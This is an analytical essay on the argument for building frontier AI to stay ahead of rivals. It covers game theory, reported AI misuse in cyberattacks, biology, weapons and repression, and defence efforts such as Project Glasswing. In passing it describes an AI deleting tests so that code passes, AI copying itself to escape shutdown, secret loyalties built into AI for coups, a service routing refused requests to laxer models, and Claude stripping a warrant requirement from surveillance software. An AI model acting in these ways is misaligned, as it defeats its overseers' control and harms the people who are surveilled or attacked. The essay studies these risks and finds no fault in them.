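# Does the threat of hostile AI justify building advanced AI?

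## What is the argument for building advanced AI because rivals will?

A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time. Some of their leaders say the technology could do enormous harm. A common reason they give for building it anyway is that somebody more hostile or less careful will if they do not. Governments reason the same way about other governments, and American officials mostly have China in mind. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reports that Western experts generally put the best American models around six months ahead of the best Chinese ones. This gap, the American lead, is the time Chinese developers would need to match the present capability of the best American models.

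Most versions of the argument concern one of two levels of capability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. An example would be a single system that could keep a firm's accounts, research its legal disputes and write its software without being rebuilt for each job. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, such as a system that could do decades of a university department's research in a week. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Definitions vary. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires an AGI to match the most competent humans in every cognitive field, while a few writers hold that AGI already exists.

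### Four premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Hostile actors will have dangerous AI even if the country or company in question abstains.
2. Having advanced AI of its own would reduce the harm those actors can do.
3. The danger it adds by building is smaller than the danger it removes.
4. No safer alternative would work.

Suppose a hostile government will soon have AI that finds unknown flaws in the software of power stations. A country with equally good AI could find and repair those flaws first. Building that AI carries some risk, but the country should build it if leaving the power stations open to attack is riskier, no treaty would hold the hostile government back, and ordinary security work would not find the flaws in time.

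The conclusion depends on all four premises. If the hostile government would not have built such a system, there was nothing to defend against. If the flaws are easier to exploit than to repair, the country has added a second dangerous system to the world and is hardly safer. A workable treaty would defeat the argument even if the other three premises were true.

The builder's own AI can also be dangerous, even if nobody has bad intentions. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. A programming system that is told to make some software pass its tests, and deletes the tests instead, is misaligned in a small way. Loss of control is a far more serious failure, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or reverse. For example, if a system copied itself to computers around the world, switching off the original would not stop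 it. The most extreme outcome is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term prospects. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if everyone survived its founding. Supporters of building advanced AI fear that a rival's AI would produce such a dictatorship, while critics fear that their own side's might.

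### Three conclusions

People who accept the premises recommend different things. Some want to keep building frontier AI at whatever pace safety allows. Others want to keep a lead over the rival, which a country can do by holding the rival back as well as by moving faster itself. Still others want to race for dominance. Racing means speeding up AI development to reach a capability before a rival does, usually to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one actor overpower all others. A state would have such an advantage if it could find and destroy all its rivals' nuclear weapons before they launched any.

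The premises may support continued development without supporting a race. In the power-station case, the country needs AI good enough to find the flaws in time, which doesn't require reaching superintelligence first. Racing also adds dangers that steadier work does not, so anyone who recommends it must show that it also removes enough extra danger to make up for them. Careful development, with or without a lead, is a safer alternative to a race, so supporters of racing can't establish the premise about alternatives just by showing that giving up AI altogether would fail. Much of the public case argues only that.

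One way to close the gap is to argue that second place is worthless. If the first state to reach superintelligence could overpower all the others, a country that developed AI steadily and finished a few months behind would have gained very little from its care. People who want a race and people who want only to stay ahead therefore disagree most about whether AI could give anyone such an advantage.

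### Who holds which

President Donald Trump gave the shortest statement of the argument in September 2026, when a reporter at his golf resort in Ireland asked whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. He answered that the United States led China and that "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The only reason he offered for keeping the lead was that somebody will win the contest outright. He allowed for guardrails but gave no specifics. House Speaker Mike Johnson made a more modest version of the argument the same day, accepting some safety measures but no loss of "our edge". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further than either that month, saying, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* (Elgan, 2026) quotes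 his remark in order to dispute it.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, called in 2024 for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the top recommendation in its report that year, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025).

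Chris Brose, president of the defence technology firm Anduril, argues that a country that falls behind in AI might never catch up. *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026), a Washington Post column, reports his comparison with the Cold War. If the Soviet Union pulled ahead in long-range missiles, the United States could catch up by building missiles faster. AI may be different because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. For example, a model might find a cheaper way to train models, and its developer could use that method to train a better model, which might find further savings. A country that got ahead in this process would improve faster than its pursuers, and Brose warns of "losing a lead that is never recoverable". He says the United States should be as careful as it can, but "we cannot slow down".

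Brose's conclusion holds only if self-improving AI keeps making gains quickly and the country that made them can keep them from its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt both conditions. Extra computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, which would make advancing the frontier harder than catching up with it, and a follower can steal the leader's model or train its own on the leader's outputs. They concede that self-improving AI could still open a large gap. Brose may be right, but "never" is a prediction about a process that nobody has yet seen completed.

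Many people want America to keep its lead over China in AI without racing. Chhabra (2025), a former national security official who works for the AI company Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Denying China those chips would preserve an American lead even if no American company sped up. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* include extending the lead over China to gain time for managing risks and leverage in negotiations. Beall (2025) told a House committee that America should out-compete China commercially and militarily, but that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", and that a deal might be possible if each side could verify that the other was keeping to it. In *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), an article for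 the American Enterprise Institute, the foreign-policy scholar Hal Brands supports slowing down while keeping the lead, provided that China shows similar restraint.

Companies make this argument about one another as well as about China, though they more often fear that a rival company will be careless than hostile. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that not building AI would forgo its benefits or put it in the hands of authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. He says his company has therefore tried to build carefully and make its competitors compete on safety. In the same essay, he asks the industry to slow down. The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026) adds his qualification that the United States can slow down only to the extent that China does not catch up. He therefore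 sides with those who would keep developing AI and keep a lead.

Other executives have talked more openly about winning a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's 2025 inauguration to tell the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has called for measures that speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. The argument can also serve companies' financial interests. OpenAI, for example, has told the US government that rules on the use of copyrighted material would damage the country's prospects against China. Companies that profit from the belief that rivals will go ahead regardless are poor sources on whether it is true, though an argument can serve its maker's interests and still be sound.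 David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, was blunter when the company heads called for regulation in September 2026. He wrote that they were setting the pace, and that the "easiest way not to build superintelligence" was for them to agree not to build it.

### The case against racing

The four premises don't name a particular country, so a Chinese official could apply them to the United States. If both governments acted on them, each would make the other's fear come true. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one state's measures to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind. For example, if a country builds a missile shield only to protect its cities, its neighbour may build more missiles to get through it. Beijing is already suspicious of American proposals for restraint. Thorbecke (2026)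 writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing sees calls to slow AI development as an attempt to hold China back.

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to AGI or superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers. First, the United States could lose, since at most one side can win and nothing guarantees which side that would be. Second, the race could set off a war by pushing states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons and by making each side unsure of the balance of power, or afraid that it was about to shift. Third, people could lose control of the AI, so that neither government wins, a danger that earlier arms races did not have. They think hurry makes this more likely because developers cut back on safety work. They also deny that the race has already begun. They say China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first, so an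 American rush to build it might lead China to compete. They recommend that Washington focus on AI safety instead, both on its own and with others.

AI Frontiers also warns that a system able to defeat every foreign army could overcome every domestic check on whoever ran it, so a democracy that won the race might lose its constitutional government. The article's main point is that the assumptions used to justify racing are also reasons not to race. The more power superintelligence would give its owner, the stronger a rival's motive to attack before it is finished, and the worse the result if its owner cannot control it.

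Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also wrote the 2026 paper with a third author, argue that racing is against a state's own interest, even if that state is likely to win. This is the claim that should most trouble a hard-headed government. They grant supporters of racing most of their assumptions, including that AGI is feasible soon and that it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. They then score the possible outcomes for one state and revise the scores as they introduce their objections.

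| Outcome for one state | As supporters of racing see it | After counting the added dangers of a race | After doubting that the winner could dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both sides race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the supporters' scores, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Racing earns it 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 2, though they would each have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy on the final scores. They are right in the strict sense, because a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. But it loses nothing either, and it still does better by racing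 if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival, and no influence over it, should still race.

The case for restraint therefore depends on how much it influences the rival. If the rival races with probability *p* when this state races and probability *q* when it holds back, then on the final scores racing is worth 3 − 2*p* on average and holding back is worth 3 − 3*q*. Holding back is better when *q* is less than two-thirds of *p*. If an American race made a Chinese one certain, American restraint would be better only if it brought the chance of a Chinese race below two in three. As the two philosophers warn, the scores mean little beyond their order, and a different set would move the threshold. They think restraint has a real effect on rivals, because a state that races persuades others that they must race too, and they count on cooperation, and perhaps deterrence, to strengthen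 that effect. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race regardless, which they consider unrealistic.

They also mention, but set aside, the possibility that human extinction would be substantially worse than domination by a rival. If it is, and if a race makes extinction likely enough, "both sides race" could score lower than "only the rival races", and a state would do better not to race even if it knew its rival was racing.

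## How much harm could hostile states and criminals do with AI?

Building AI to guard against hostile actors can reduce danger overall only if those actors pose a large enough threat of misuse, which means people deliberately using AI to do serious harm. Estimates of that threat draw on real incidents, experiments and forecasts, which deserve very different degrees of trust.

Most of what the public knows about real incidents comes from the companies whose models the attackers used. Each company sees only its own customers and decides which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose cases that were notable or new, so they are a poor guide to how common misuse is.

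### Cyberattack

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its model Claude to break into computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one sequence Claude worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes. But Claude's reports included supposedly stolen passwords that didn't work and public information presented as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic regarded these errors as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

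Within a year, much smaller groups were working in a similar way. A team of Chinese speakers that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations, and one of its automated programs found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month. A lone French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records, some listing people's political opinions, from a political campaign platform. In about 34 hours, a criminal with ties to the extortion group ShinyHunters took login credentials for more than 40 companies. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, did nearly all of that work. States also continued their operations. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and copied over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

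Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they organised AI systems to work together, rather than for their technical skill. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary of the analysis, gives the most common use as writing malware and other offensive tools, which 67.3 per cent of the accounts did. That figure describes what attackers wanted from AI, but not how much damage AI added, because records of banned accounts can't show what the same people would have managed without it.

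The attackers in these cases stole information and demanded money. None of them is known to have cut off a city's power or killed anyone, though some of the ShinyHunters criminals claimed they could control the current in an energy company's home car chargers.

Forecasts are much worse. Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He was writing about loss of control, where agents attack without anyone telling them to, but a hostile government that could direct such a swarm could presumably do as much damage. The forecast is one executive's judgement, and the damage would depend on how quickly defenders could respond.

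### Biological weapons

Anthropic's 2026 report includes five cases of scientists using Claude for biology that could also serve a weapons programme. The company does not claim that any of them intended harm. In one case, a service that evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude. One request concerned a grant application for work to make a virus spread more easily, to be done at a military research institute. Anthropic's filters blocked it, and the service's developer then routed refused questions to more permissive models. In another case, a researcher planning bird flu experiments could use only Anthropic's weakest models because of the filters, and these gave mostly clerical help. Because these were trained scientists, some with state support, their cases don't settle whether AI could turn a beginner into a threat.

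Researchers have tested how much more beginners can do with AI than with other public tools, a difference they call uplift. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the making of a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

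The AI group did better on some lesser measures. Its members tended to get further through each task, and 68.8 per cent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances. Only nine people finished the core sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it is evidence against a very large one. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so those filters can't explain the weak result. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

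AI helps beginners much more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models answered over 17 per cent of questions correctly, compared with about 5 per cent for novices who had only the internet. Accuracy was therefore about three and a half times as high with AI; the paper's headline figure of 4.16 compares the odds of a correct answer. The exception was a test of long written answers on virology, where the two groups scored about the same. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from these two experiments that AI may help substantially more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

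Planning an attack lies somewhere between the two. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study led by Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues asked non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper, using either a language model or an ordinary search engine. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The model sometimes gave instruction as good as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement only in the radiological plans and found none in biology.

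The newest trial provides the weakest evidence. The AI developer Reflection had novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using either its own model, Beam, or Kimi K3, again without any laboratory work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model materially helps novices. But the trial was small, one participant's result was very different from the rest, and the findings were not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that the models don't help. Comparing the two models also doesn't show how much either helps beyond an internet search.

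The laboratory trial is better evidence, but it tested models from mid-2025, and developers have released far stronger ones since. Anthropic writes that its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology, and that it can't offer the same assurance about today's. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites work in which current frontier models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. The review also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

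The International AI Safety Report 2026, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led with experts from many countries, says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices cause harm. These precautions are weaker evidence of danger than a test showing that the models did provide such help. The report says governments face an "evidence dilemma", because they may impose measures that prove useless if they act early, but may be too late if they wait for proof.

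Forecasts of a biological catastrophe rest mainly on judgement. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an engineered pandemic causing an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in thirty. His estimate predates today's language models and covers engineered pandemics from any source, with or without AI.

### Military force

Anthropic found six cases of people using Claude for conventional weapons programmes: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in Yemen used it to write guidance software for rockets and was also working on a missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres. It test-fired a guided rocket and, within hours, asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

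A team of Russian freelancers wrote software for a swarm of attack drones that could pick out targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. They tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. In China, a researcher with apparent links to military institutes built software for planning how to suppress air defences. Partway through the project, the researcher changed its default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan.

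The weapons developers already had relevant expertise and hardware, and used Claude for work they would otherwise have given to software engineers. That can speed up a programme, but better software won't make a group much more dangerous unless it also has explosives, factories and trained people. Anthropic has begun to test models on simulated weapons and targeting tasks, and reports steady progress. Simulations leave out most of what makes war difficult, such as supply and an enemy who adapts.

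States already have the factories and trained people, so they stand to gain the most military power from AI. The most serious forecast is that one state will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that Brose warns nobody could make up. None of the six cases comes close to that. A state would need AI that transforms its whole military, and its rivals would have to fail to copy it or strike first. AI in nuclear command or autonomous weapons could also start a war that no government wanted.

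### Repression and seizure of power

AI-assisted repression has already reached a national scale. A consultant in Mali did most of the engineering with Claude on a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes a dossier on the owner of any phone number. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform runs on local computers with other models, so the ban did not shut it down.

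Other governments have used AI for more routine police work. An Iranian organisation with links to domestic security agencies claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in one year, and used Claude to analyse more than 155,000 tweets. In China, Claude refused a request from a user at a police academy but later drafted guidance for the user that named ten private citizens for "control". A local security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents abroad and asked it for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI also saw signs, among its own users, of a large, costly and long-running campaign by Chinese police to silence critics.

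All three states repressed people long before they had language models. AI has made repression cheaper because one consultant or clerk can now do what used to take a department. A poor government can therefore afford surveillance that only rich ones could build before.

Hostile states also use AI to interfere in other countries' politics. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* disclosed two such campaigns. Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to forge "leaked" documents and write scripts for fake recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), the Bolivian government had to deny a fake recording about cutting off La Paz's water supply. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about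 a dozen outlets. OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4, and they were the first campaigns it had reported that it considers high-impact.

These scores measure how far a campaign spread, not how much AI contributed to it. Local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for, produced much of the Russian centre's material themselves. OpenAI said both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The people running the Russian accounts mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors (NPR, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). False stories in established news outlets reached more people than fake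 social media accounts did, and people were persuading editors to run stories long before AI.

The larger fear is that AI could help someone seize power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and coups have failed when enough of those people refused. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. A head of state could replace these people with AI systems that obey no one else. A developer could build secret loyalties into systems that an army later adopts. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

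Such a coup would need far more capable and widely used AI than any army has today, and nobody is known to have attempted one. The plotters could also be in a democracy, and the people who build an AI system are best placed to tamper with it.

### The vulnerable world argument

Small groups can't raise armies or run secret police, but a powerful enough technology might let them do as much damage as a state. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks readers to imagine that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make at home from common materials. In fact they need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to produce. Physicists in the 1930s could not have changed that. Bostrom argues that if the weapons had been easy to make, cities would not have survived for long, because somebody would always have been willing to destroy one.

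Ordinary policing and deterrence don't prevent every crime, so they would fail in a world where a technology let individuals destroy cities. Suppose one person in ten million were willing and able to do so, which would be 800 people in a world of eight billion. Even an extraordinarily good police force that stopped 99 per cent of them would leave eight cities destroyed. Threats of punishment don't deter people who expect to die or to escape detection. Bostrom thinks a world with such a technology would need policing that could stop nearly everyone in advance, which might mean constant surveillance of the whole population. He also describes a vulnerability among states, in which a technology gives an advantage to whichever government strikes first.

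AI would be such a technology only if four things were all true. It would have to supply whatever small groups now lack. Their attack would have to cause mass death, as a pandemic could, before anyone could contain it. People whom developers want to exclude would have to be able to get capable AI, and some of those people would have to want mass death.

There is little doubt about the last condition. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s and failed, despite having money and trained scientists. It later killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Attackers also seem able to get access to AI. In Anthropic's cases, they got round its regional blocks, stole other customers' access or switched to models with weaker safeguards. It is much less certain that AI can supply the missing skill. The laboratory trial suggests that the models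 of mid-2025 could not do so reliably for beginners, and nobody has published a comparable trial of the best current models with people who have some training. It is also uncertain whether vaccines and other defences could contain an attack. So nobody has shown that AI makes the world vulnerable in Bostrom's sense, but it could do so without much warning, because developers release new models faster than scientists can run eight-week trials.

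Bostrom's remedy has a serious drawback, because a government that could watch everyone closely enough to stop a lone attacker could also stop any opposition, using much the same tools as the platform in Mali.

### Serious, catastrophic and existential harm

These threats differ in scale. A serious harm may cost lives or billions of dollars, but the society it strikes recovers within years. A catastrophic harm kills millions of people or wrecks the economies of whole regions, but humanity as a whole recovers. Humanity never recovers from an existential catastrophe. The table sorts the main harms on this scale. The placements are judgements, and the worst cases are the least certain.

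| Harm | Who could cause it | How bad it could be | Could it be permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft, extortion and influence campaigns | States, criminals and lone activists | Serious | No |
| Long failure of power, payment or communication networks | Mainly states | Serious, or catastrophic if it spread widely | Very unlikely |
| Engineered pandemic | States, and small groups if AI supplied the skill they lack | Catastrophic, possibly existential | Only if it killed nearly everyone or survivors never recovered |
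| War with AI-enabled weapons | States | Catastrophic, possibly existential if nuclear | Only in the most extreme cases |
| Repression within one country | States | Serious, or catastrophic for the people under it | It could last for generations, but outsiders could still help to end it |
| Unbreakable world dictatorship | A state, or a faction that had captured one | Existential | Yes |

AI has already contributed to theft, extortion, influence campaigns and national repression. The catastrophic and existential entries are forecasts. Small groups could approach that scale of harm mainly with biological weapons, and even then permanent ruin would require a pandemic far worse than any in recorded history. Creating a world dictatorship would require the power of a state, and probably a decisive strategic advantage over all other states.

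People who argue for building AI because of China's ambitions therefore can't simply count the danger from terrorists and criminals as further support. An American lead might stop Beijing from dominating the world, but it would not by itself stop a cult from making a pathogen or a gang from robbing a hospital. The attackers in Anthropic's cases used American models. Some would have found other models, but the companies building AI to keep ahead of hostile actors were also supplying it to them.

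## Would having the most advanced AI protect a country?

The second premise is that a country's own advanced AI would reduce the harm hostile actors can do. Whether this is true depends on the offence–defence balance, or how hard it is to attack compared with defending at a given level of technology. In the First World War, machine guns and barbed wire made it much easier to hold ground than to take it. If AI makes it easy to break into computers but repairs remain slow, a country with the best AI could be less safe than it was before anyone had such AI. The balance also differs between threats, so a lead in AI that protects a country's banks might do little for its hospitals in a pandemic.

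### How much a head start is worth

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. Their model of hacking concerns zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker has found in a program and its defenders have not. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender finds and repairs *D* of them, also at random. On average the attacker is left with this many usable flaws:

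*A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

An attacker who can find half the flaws in a program will find 50 if it has 100. If the defender had the same tools earlier and used them to repair 90 of those flaws, 10 remain and the attacker finds about 5.

Without a head start, both sides' tools improve together, and the result depends on how good the tools have become.

| Flaws that each side finds, out of 100 | Usable flaws left to the attacker |
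|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides can find only a few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so better tools help the attacker. Better tools start to help the defender instead once it can find nearly all the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of invasion. An army too small to cover its border leaves gaps the enemy can break through, but if both armies grow, the defender eventually has enough troops to cover the whole border.

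In this model the defender doesn't need better AI than the attacker, because its safety depends on how many flaws it has repaired when the attack comes. If the attacker's tools improved until they found 90 flaws, only about 9 of those would still be usable against a defender who had already repaired 90.

Real software differs from the model in ways that mostly hurt the defender. If the defender has found 90 flaws but repaired only ten, the attacker still has 45. Programmers also keep writing new code, and an update that adds 20 flaws gives the same attacker about ten more. Attackers can choose where to search, and one who looks where the defender's tools are weak might find all ten of the remaining flaws instead of the five that a random search would find. But an attacker with the same tools as the defender may find only flaws that the defender has already repaired. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest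 that automated tools may overlap more in the flaws they find than human testers do, which would favour defence.

The model also counts flaws without accounting for how many an attacker needs. A thief who needs only one flaw can do almost as well with five to choose from as with 50. More ambitious attacks may need several flaws at once, and a defender who removes most flaws makes those attacks much harder. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz, used four zero-days in Windows.

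### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic deliberately gave defenders a head start by withholding its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and offering it to organisations that maintain important software. It did so because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, along with more than 40 other organisations. The company promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

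Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, says the project's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its main systems and rated 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser.

Repairs have come much more slowly in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. According to Anthropic's public tally (2026), Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in such software by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 per cent as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the projects concerned, more than half of them without an outside review. The projects had released repairs for 629, about one in eight of the flaws reported and one in sixty of the possible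 flaws. Users must also install a repair before it protects them.

Some of this delay was to be expected. In May, Anthropic said that most of its reports were recent and that it was probably missing repairs projects had made without announcing them. But it said maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, counts only 217 repairs, 15 of them from the two months in which Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German website, explains that Anthropic's figure is higher because it covers every reported flaw for which a project has released a repair, while VulnCheck counted the entries marked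 as fixed in Anthropic's ledger. Anthropic's figure is the better measure of progress, though it is still small.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the flaws were never very dangerous. That may be right, but attackers would also leave the flaws alone if defenders had repaired them in time, and the number alone doesn't show which explanation is right. VulnCheck has better evidence from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its developers rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated six as minor, with nine still to assess. False alarms take up time that volunteers could have spent on real flaws.

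The public record leaves out much of what Glasswing achieved, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without announcing it. Companies also repair their own code faster. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model that anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. KIberblick's own small scanning service has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and 80 per cent of those flaws have been repaired. KIberblick credits this to checking every finding before a maintainer sees it, rather than to its choice of model.

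Security experts disagree about how much the best model adds. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls the belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models "just not true". But Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos as it had in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of its simulated attacks. Neither result directly refutes Schneier, because Mozilla compared different versions of the browser and the institute measured skill at attacking. Anthropic accepts that public models can find many flaws but says they miss the most sophisticated ones.

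The advantage of having the best model does not last long. Language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding software flaws, rose from under 20 per cent at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, which would end the head start between December 2026 and June 2027.

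A technical lead gives defenders a head start only if the model's owner lets them use it first. If Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone in April, criminals would have had it on the same day as the power companies. A country doesn't have to build the model to benefit from it. In June Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. But a country that relies on somebody else's model risks losing access to it. The US government has since used export controls to order the suspension of all access to two later Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

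### Proofs and encryption

Defenders could avoid racing attackers to find a certain kind of flaw by proving that a program has none. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude did this for 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse. Unlike a test, which checks only some inputs, a formal proof covers every input within stated limits, so even a better attacker can't find a crash that the proof rules out. This kind of work used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years.

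The proofs cover less than the number of libraries might suggest. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that the code won't crash or misuse memory when called in 239 particular ways, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one kind of processor and operating system. They don't stop a criminal who tricks an employee into giving up a password. Still, proofs favour defence in a way that finding flaws doesn't, because an attacker who later gets the same AI gains nothing against the code the proofs cover.

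Encryption is a better argument for having the strongest model. Governments are adopting lattice cryptography, methods that quantum computers should be unable to break. In August 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published two standards that use it, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signing data. A very capable model might find a weakness in such a system, or add to the evidence that it is secure.

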